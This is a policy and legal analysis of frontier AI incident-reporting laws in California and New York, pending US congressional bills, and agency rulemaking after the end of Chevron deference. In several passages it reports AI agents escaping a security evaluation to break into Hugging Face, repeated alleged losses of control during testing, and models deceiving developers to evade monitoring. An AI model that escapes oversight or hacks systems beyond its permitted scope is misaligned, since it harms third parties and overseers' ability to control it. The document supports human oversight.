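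New York's courts defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute if it takes special competence, such as knowledge of how an industry operates, but not if it depends only on reading the statute. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), the state's highest court rejected the insurance superintendent's formula for lost-earnings benefits because the dispute was only about how to read the statute. New York also has a rough counterpart to the major questions doctrine. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the same court struck down a health council's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the council had written a whole policy on a subject that legislators had repeatedly failed to settle.

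Of the three states, Illinois gives agencies the most deference. Its courts decide questions of law for themselves but give substantial weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. They still strike down regulations that conflict with the statute. In *Hartney Fuel Oil Co. v. Hamer* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected tax regulations that let a seller set the location of a sale just by accepting orders in a low-tax town, because the legislature had taxed the whole business of selling.

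### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
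2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

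A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for not reporting. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but there is no stated penalty if they fail to do so.

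In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union.

The officials were probably right. Nothing published about the breach suggests that anyone was hurt, so the two categories that require death or bodily injury seem not to apply. A cyberattack by unsupervised agents fits the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. A risk normally materialises when the feared harm happens. A lawyer could argue that this one materialised as soon as the agents attacked, so that any resulting harm counts,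 however small. The wording barely allows that reading, which would also make the $1 billion threshold almost irrelevant.

The deception category is the closest, because it requires no injury. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But an agent can escape without deceiving anyone. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An agent that isn't monitored doesn't need to deceive anyone to escape. If an escape without deception doesn't count, a developer that monitors its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report, which can't be what the legislature wanted.

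### Whether a regulation could have covered the breach

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, almost certainly couldn't have widened the definition. SB 53 lets the office make regulations only to designate federal reporting standards that developers may follow instead of California's. Under *Yamaha*, a court would first ask whether a new definition fell within that power, and it plainly would not. The Governor can issue binding orders under California's emergency services law, but only to carry out that law, not SB 53.

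To keep some definitions up to date, the legislature also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only advise the legislature on these three, and it isn't required to review the definition of an incident.

The bill's history supports the same conclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written days before the final votes, lists changes made to meet opponents' objections. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and they narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*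 also describes a weakened duty to report hacking.

The Act also has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which applies to its whistleblower protections. Under that definition, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The reporting definition leaves out property damage, and a court would probably infer from the difference that the legislature deliberately chose the narrower definition for reports.

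The office's best counterargument is a clause that requires courts to construe the Act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which include informing the government promptly about emerging risks. That clause could help in a close dispute over what counts as deceiving a developer, but it can't give the office a power to make regulations that the legislature withheld.

The office also could not adopt a wider definition just by announcing it on its website, because California's administrative procedure law requires notice and comment for any general rule that an agency uses to implement or interpret a statute. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state supreme court held that a labour agency's written policy on overtime for maritime workers was void because the agency had skipped that procedure. If the office instead argued for a broad reading in a single case, courts would give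 that reading only the weight due to an agency interpretation under *Yamaha*, and a developer would quote the officials who said that the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify.

Such a regulation would probably also fail under Illinois's more generous rule. Illinois courts give weight to an agency's reading of an ambiguous word, but "death or bodily injury" unambiguously excludes an incident in which nobody was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois's own frontier law, SB 315, as similar to California's. Deference wouldn't help an Illinois agency much unless that law gave it the power to make rules.

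California's Office of Emergency Services has some discretion under SB 53. The legislature told it to set up a system for reporting incidents and listed four items every report must include, such as the date and whether the developer was using the model internally. The office could probably add questions to the form, and it could invite developers to report lesser incidents voluntarily.

It might also use its power to designate federal standards in an unexpected way. SB 53 lets it designate a federal "guidance document", so the standard need not be binding federal law. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document violates California law if it then fails to do so. The October 2026 federal practices, which define a control incident broadly, could in theory become enforceable this way. But they would first have to be at least substantially equivalent to California's reporting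 requirements, which is doubtful because they only invite companies to share information. A developer that preferred the narrower state definition could also decline to opt in.

### Tests and auditors in California

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties. When it releases a model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The law does not require developers to notify the state of a training run, run particular tests or hire an outside evaluator.

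SB 53 therefore imposes part of the second duty. The state gets summaries of test results, but it can't use the Act to demand the full results or choose the tests. However, the Act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if a large developer's framework promises an outside evaluation before each release and the developer skips one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A developer that promises less takes on less legal risk, and the legislature set no minimum for how rigorous the tests must be.

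An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. An agency that tried to impose audits by regulation would therefore face the same objection, based on the bill's history, as one that widened the definition of an incident.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 deal with who may act as an AI auditor. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Government Operations Agency must publish its application criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire a verification organisation or a registered auditor.

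### The September order and the November report

On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend stronger safeguards by November 16. He wanted advice on, among other things, extending reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and requiring a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous models. As CalMatters describes the order, he asked for changes in state law, so he evidently didn't think the office could solve the problem by itself.

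The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day it was due, and Newsom released it two days later. It recommends reporting a wider range of incidents and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The new deadline would be shorter than the 72 hours in the fourth duty.

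The recommendations on testing go well beyond SB 53. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards that developers must meet throughout the training and use of a model. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into test procedures, have enough access to models to run them, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The experts also suggest that officials might assign auditors to evaluations, so that developers wouldn't choose their own. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told state senators in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

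The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would be enough. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The report also suggests letting the state cap the use of AI to design more capable AI.

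None of this is binding, and the 2025 definition stands for now. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. If they give an agency power to set the standards, a California court would review the agency's rules under the more deferential of the two tests in *Yamaha*.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance under general laws much older than the state's AI statutes. These claims don't depend on whether OpenAI had to report anything. He is seeking damages and an order to stop the conduct. The judge will interpret the law without deferring to Bonta, because he is a party to the case and has made no rule.

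The complaint also suggests how much the reporting threshold misses. According to NPR, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Some of the alleged events may have been minor, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But if the number is roughly right, the state learned far more from one investigation than it was ever likely to learn from its reporting law. A lawsuit still can't replace a reporting duty, because it comes after the harm and binds only the company that lost.

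### New York's wider power to make rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and brought several other definitions closer to California's. It also gave rulemaking authority to the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

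| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who can make rules | Office of Emergency Services, only to accept federal standards | DIGIT |
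| Largest penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident, so a developer might say that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. The trigger for New York's deadline settles this question. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) warns companies that the deadline can start to run during the investigation.

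So far the Department of Financial Services has mostly filled in administrative details. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that registration would begin in November. The department has since launched an online portal and told large developers to register by January 1. It lets developers amend their reports when they learn more. It has also made the recurring summaries of risks from internal use due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the developer and DIGIT agree on another reasonable schedule.

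These steps are easy to defend because the legislature had already created the duties to register and report and left others to set the dates and forms. The quarterly date may be vulnerable because it comes from guidance, and New York agencies generally have to adopt binding general requirements through a formal procedure. If the state penalised a developer for filing on the 31st day, the developer could argue that guidance isn't law. Putting the date in a regulation would remove that argument.

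A regulation that widened the definition of a critical safety incident would be much riskier, even though DIGIT, unlike California's office, has the power to make rules. The New York bill of 2025 required reports of events with only a potential for serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If DIGIT adopted that broader standard by regulation, a developer would point out that the legislature had included it in the 2025 bill and then moved towards California's definitions. Under *Kurcsics*, a court would decide without deference whether an incident has to involve an injury. The developer could also invoke *Boreali*, since DIGIT would be reopening a compromise that legislators had just reached.

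DIGIT has more freedom with the technical parts of the Act. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It is hard to judge whether a particular pattern of evasion meets that test without knowing how models behave, and New York courts defer to agencies on that kind of question. A regulation could list examples, such as a model that disables its own logging. But the courts' deference depends on the agency's competence, and the department's long experience is with finance, so DIGIT would need to show that its own staff or advisers understand AI.

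The same distinction helps to sort proposals for reform. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's new regulation. They want common standards for describing and analysing incidents, and they want to make reporting cheaper because they think the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. DIGIT could probably do much of this through its forms and regulations. They also argue that the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of the danger from AI agents, and would rather look at a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Only the legislature can make that change, because it wrote the figure of 10^26 operations into the Act.

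GovAI's brief recommends mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. California would need a new statute for both. In New York, DIGIT could try to require an investigation as a follow-up to an incident that a developer already has to report, but a company would object that paying outside investigators is a new duty. National Law Review doesn't list prescribed tests or compulsory outside audits among the Act's main requirements. A developer's framework must cover third-party evaluation, as in California, and the state can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its framework. On November 17, New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws, so courts may have to interpret those frameworks before they hear any challenge to DIGIT's rules.

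## Writing a delegation that will hold

California's legislature defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the office receiving the reports could not have extended the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Congress could make the opposite mistake by telling an agency to adopt whatever AI rules it considers appropriate, which would invite a lawsuit over how far that power goes. A statute with a good chance of surviving in court settles the basic questions itself and specifies which other questions the agency may answer.

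### What Congress should decide

Most of the older statutes fail for frontier AI because they cover the wrong companies, so a new statute should first say whom it binds. It should cover developers however they offer a model, so that no developer can avoid the statute by arguing that a chatbot is a service and not a product, and it should cover models that a company uses only internally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* covers both by referring to models "made available or used" in interstate commerce.

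The statute should then name each thing the agency may demand, because a power to require reports does not support an order to run tests. It should also make clear whether developers must comply. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators "request" figures on how far developers have automated their own research, and a developer can decline a request. The sponsors may intend only that, since the provision concerns testing agreements between government and industry, but if they want to compel developers to provide the figures, the bill should say "require".

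Congress should also state the purpose of the power. An agency using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has to connect every AI incident to defense supply or infrastructure. A purpose such as reducing serious risks to public safety would cover far more of the incidents that worry people. Finally, the statute should set limits, including whether the agency may delay a release. A stated purpose and some limits should easily satisfy the nondelegation rule, and they also make it harder to describe a reporting duty as control over a whole industry.

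Congress can leave the thresholds, test methods, incident categories and deadlines to the agency, because they are technical and change quickly. Courts review an agency's choices on these matters leniently once Congress has assigned them to it. But the statute should assign each one expressly, as the cyber reporting law CIRCIA does for the definition of a covered incident. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* takes this approach to transparency. It gives the Federal Trade Commission a year to set the requirements, after consulting NIST and others. The FTC would then have the kind of express instruction it lacked when it tried to ban non-compete clauses.

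### Detail that ages and breadth that invites a challenge

The FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and lets an Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" it by regulation, but not lower it. It also tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures the models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. A court would almost certainly hold the Under Secretary to the word "increase", so the law would gradually miss models it was meant to cover.

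The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill, would leave coverage almost entirely to the Commerce Department, which would set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Its sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran, wants Commerce to consult developers so that the thresholds reflect technical realities and don't impose unnecessary burdens, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This approach should age better, but developers wouldn't have to report anything until Commerce finished its rule. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to do so, and CISA missed a much longer deadline for its cyber reporting rule.

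Congress could instead define the models by capability in the statute. A draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. That definition won't become outdated, but a company may not know whether it is covered until someone has tested its model. If the statute doesn't say who decides whether a model is covered, a court will decide.

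The best compromise is probably for the statute to set a number that applies from the start and let the agency raise or lower it. The same goes for deadlines. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours in the July bill. Since the sponsors changed the deadline that much in seven weeks, the statute should let an agency adjust it later.

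Moran's bill defines reportable incidents with a list and a catch-all. Developers would have to report, among other things, a model's attempts to evade oversight, the theft of its weights, and near-misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious. Commerce could add "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" related to serious harm. Judges usually read a catch-all in light of the list before it, so Commerce could probably add a new kind of sabotage by a model but not the start of an ordinary training run.

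### The pending bills and the five duties

Moran introduced his bill on June 25, 2026. That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The last column of the table follows MeriTalk's description of that bill.

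| Duty | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Silent; large developers register every year | Silent | Silent on the start of a run; information on training due before release |
| Existing test results | Express | Express for dangerous capabilities; other details delegated | Express |
| Prescribed tests | Delegated, through minimum requirements | Silent | Express, but the government runs them; rules delegated |
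| Incident reports within 72 hours | Express | Express within 7 days; a shorter deadline delegated | Silent |
| Outside evaluator at the developer's expense | Express for large developers | Silent | Silent |

The FRONTIER Act is the most complete of the three. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control" or let the Under Secretary define it, though it does direct the Under Secretary to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. A judge would notice the difference and decide independently whether, for example, an agent that fills out the wrong government form is out of control.

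The power to prescribe tests is also uncertain. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for the frameworks in which developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk, and for outside assessments of the largest developers. Those words probably let the Under Secretary require a developer to test for a particular danger. But a developer could argue that they don't let the Under Secretary choose the exact test, because the bill elsewhere refers to risk thresholds that the developer itself uses. Adding "including required tests and test methods" would settle the point.

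The bill avoids the problem in the herring case by requiring developers to hire their own evaluators. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an independent audit every year. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a federally licensed verification organization.

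A less important flaw is that the bill numbers its definitions but later cites them by letter. The provision for raising the computation threshold therefore cites "subsection (l) of section 2", which doesn't exist. A court would probably read this as the twelfth definition, since "l" is the twelfth letter and that definition is the right one, but correcting the citation would prevent a challenger from raising the issue.

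The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency that claimed this power under an old statute would almost certainly face a challenge under the major questions doctrine, but here Congress would grant it explicitly. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional objections.

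Moran's bill has a different weakness. It requires a developer to report dangerous capabilities that it knows of or reasonably believes exist, but not to look for them, so a developer that tests less may have less to report. The bill also forbids any government to use the reports "to regulate" the developer that filed them, except to respond to dangers or enforce the reporting duty. That should encourage candour, but if Commerce later relied on the reports to justify a lower threshold, a developer might argue that this counted as using them to regulate. The bill should expressly allow Commerce to use the reports for that purpose.

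The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and again after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

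That default would stop officials from delaying a release indefinitely by adding tests. The recommendations are more likely to draw a lawsuit. Despite the name, they would determine whether a company may sell its product, so a court would probably treat them as final agency action. The statute should limit them to the listed dangers, or the NSA could demand changes unrelated to security.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would instead create a board to review failures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported the proposal in November after a series of technology outages. If the board can only investigate and recommend, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes, the bill mentions none of the five duties. The board could still help a regulator by publishing findings that justify a later rule. It would need an express power to subpoena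 records, because companies could otherwise refuse to cooperate.

Two other bills also explicitly give the government control. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require Energy Department testing above a computation threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part in the testing. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

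None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that haven't passed when the new Congress opens on January 3 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, whereas the July bill would block states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since President Trump could veto it.

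### Whether to restore Chevron by statute

Congress could also tell courts to defer to agencies again. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed this for all agencies in the Stop Corporate Capture Act in July 2024, weeks after *Loper Bright*. A narrower version would tell courts to accept an agency's reading of the one AI statute it administers if that reading is reasonable. Congress has legislated on deference before. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, it told courts how to weigh a banking regulator's views on when federal law overrides state law. *Urias-Orellana* suggests that courts would obey a deference clause, though that case concerned the application of a legal standard to facts.

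The best argument for a deference clause is that legislators writing about a technology this new will forget something, and the clause covers what they forgot. If the FRONTIER Act contained such a clause, the Under Secretary could define "loss of control", and a court would accept any reasonable definition.

But a deference clause helps only if the statute gives the agency something to interpret. It wouldn't let an agency order tests under a law that plainly covers only reports, and it probably wouldn't prevent a court from applying the major questions doctrine. Justice Thomas would hold such a clause unconstitutional. A clause covering every agency would also draw opposition from every regulated industry, and it would let each new administration switch between reasonable readings.

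By contrast, *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (Schmitt 2025) recommends that Congress write detailed laws instead of "outsourcing that responsibility" to officials. Senator Eric Schmitt chaired a working group of 20 Republican senators on the end of *Chevron*, but the report gives only his own views. His guide for drafters separates deference, which comes from courts, from delegation and discretion, which Congress grants. A drafter who keeps these separate has to name each power the agency will have.

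Schmitt wants to shrink the agencies, but people who want strong AI oversight should adopt the same habit, because agencies rarely lose once a court finds that Congress delegated discretion. The statutory detail he wants is less attractive for AI, as California's experience shows.

Congress can get most of the benefit of an AI-only deference clause from a single sentence: "The Secretary may by rule define the terms used in this Act." *Loper Bright* expressly accepts delegations of this kind, so the sentence avoids the constitutional dispute. It also covers terms that nobody thought to define. Courts would still limit this power and wouldn't, for example, let the Secretary define a hospital as a "developer". Delegating this way seems better than restoring *Chevron*, even for someone who thinks *Loper Bright* was wrong.

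### A model clause for incident reports

A clause for the fourth duty might read:

> A developer shall report each safety incident involving its covered model to the Secretary within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. To reduce serious risks to public safety or critical infrastructure, the Secretary may by rule define "covered model" and "safety incident", including near misses, and change the deadline. Until a rule defines these terms, a covered model is one trained with over 10^26 operations, and a safety incident is a significant action the model takes outside its set limits, whether or not it causes harm. This section does not authorize any restriction on development or release.

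| Phrase | Challenge it answers |
|---|---|
| "A developer shall report" | The agency invented the duty. Congress imposes it here, as it did for nuclear defects. |
| "involving its covered model" | Only the victim has to report, as is usual under CIRCIA. |
| "within 72 hours of reasonably believing" | The developer had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. |
| "To reduce serious risks" | Congress gave the agency no principle to follow, or the incident has nothing to do with the statute's purpose. |
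| "may by rule define" | The court should choose the meaning itself. "By rule" also requires public comment and reasons. |
| "including near misses" | An incident requires actual harm. |
| "change the deadline" | The agency has no power to alter a period set by Congress. |
| "Until then" | No duty exists because the agency hasn't finished its rule. |
| "outside its set limits, harmful or not" | The breach hurt nobody, or the model escaped without deceiving anyone. |
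| "authorizes no restriction" | The reporting duty is a disguised licence and therefore a major question. |

The clause would need a separate penalty provision, since a developer could cite the lack of one as evidence that reporting is optional. The word "significant" will also cause disputes until the Secretary defines it. That is tolerable for a temporary definition, though a court should hesitate to fine a developer heavily for a reasonable mistake made in the meantime.

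A more serious objection is that a Secretary who dislikes reporting could define "safety incident" so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. A court could strike down a definition that defeated the stated purpose, but it would probably allow a good deal of narrowing. If Congress doesn't trust the administration, it can replace "define" with "add to the definitions of" and move the temporary definitions into the permanent text. The Secretary could then expand the duty but not narrow it. The drawback is that developers might have to keep reporting events that everyone has come to regard as trivial, and only Congress could end the requirement. Legislators may well accept that drawback, since different parties will control the presidency and Congress from January.
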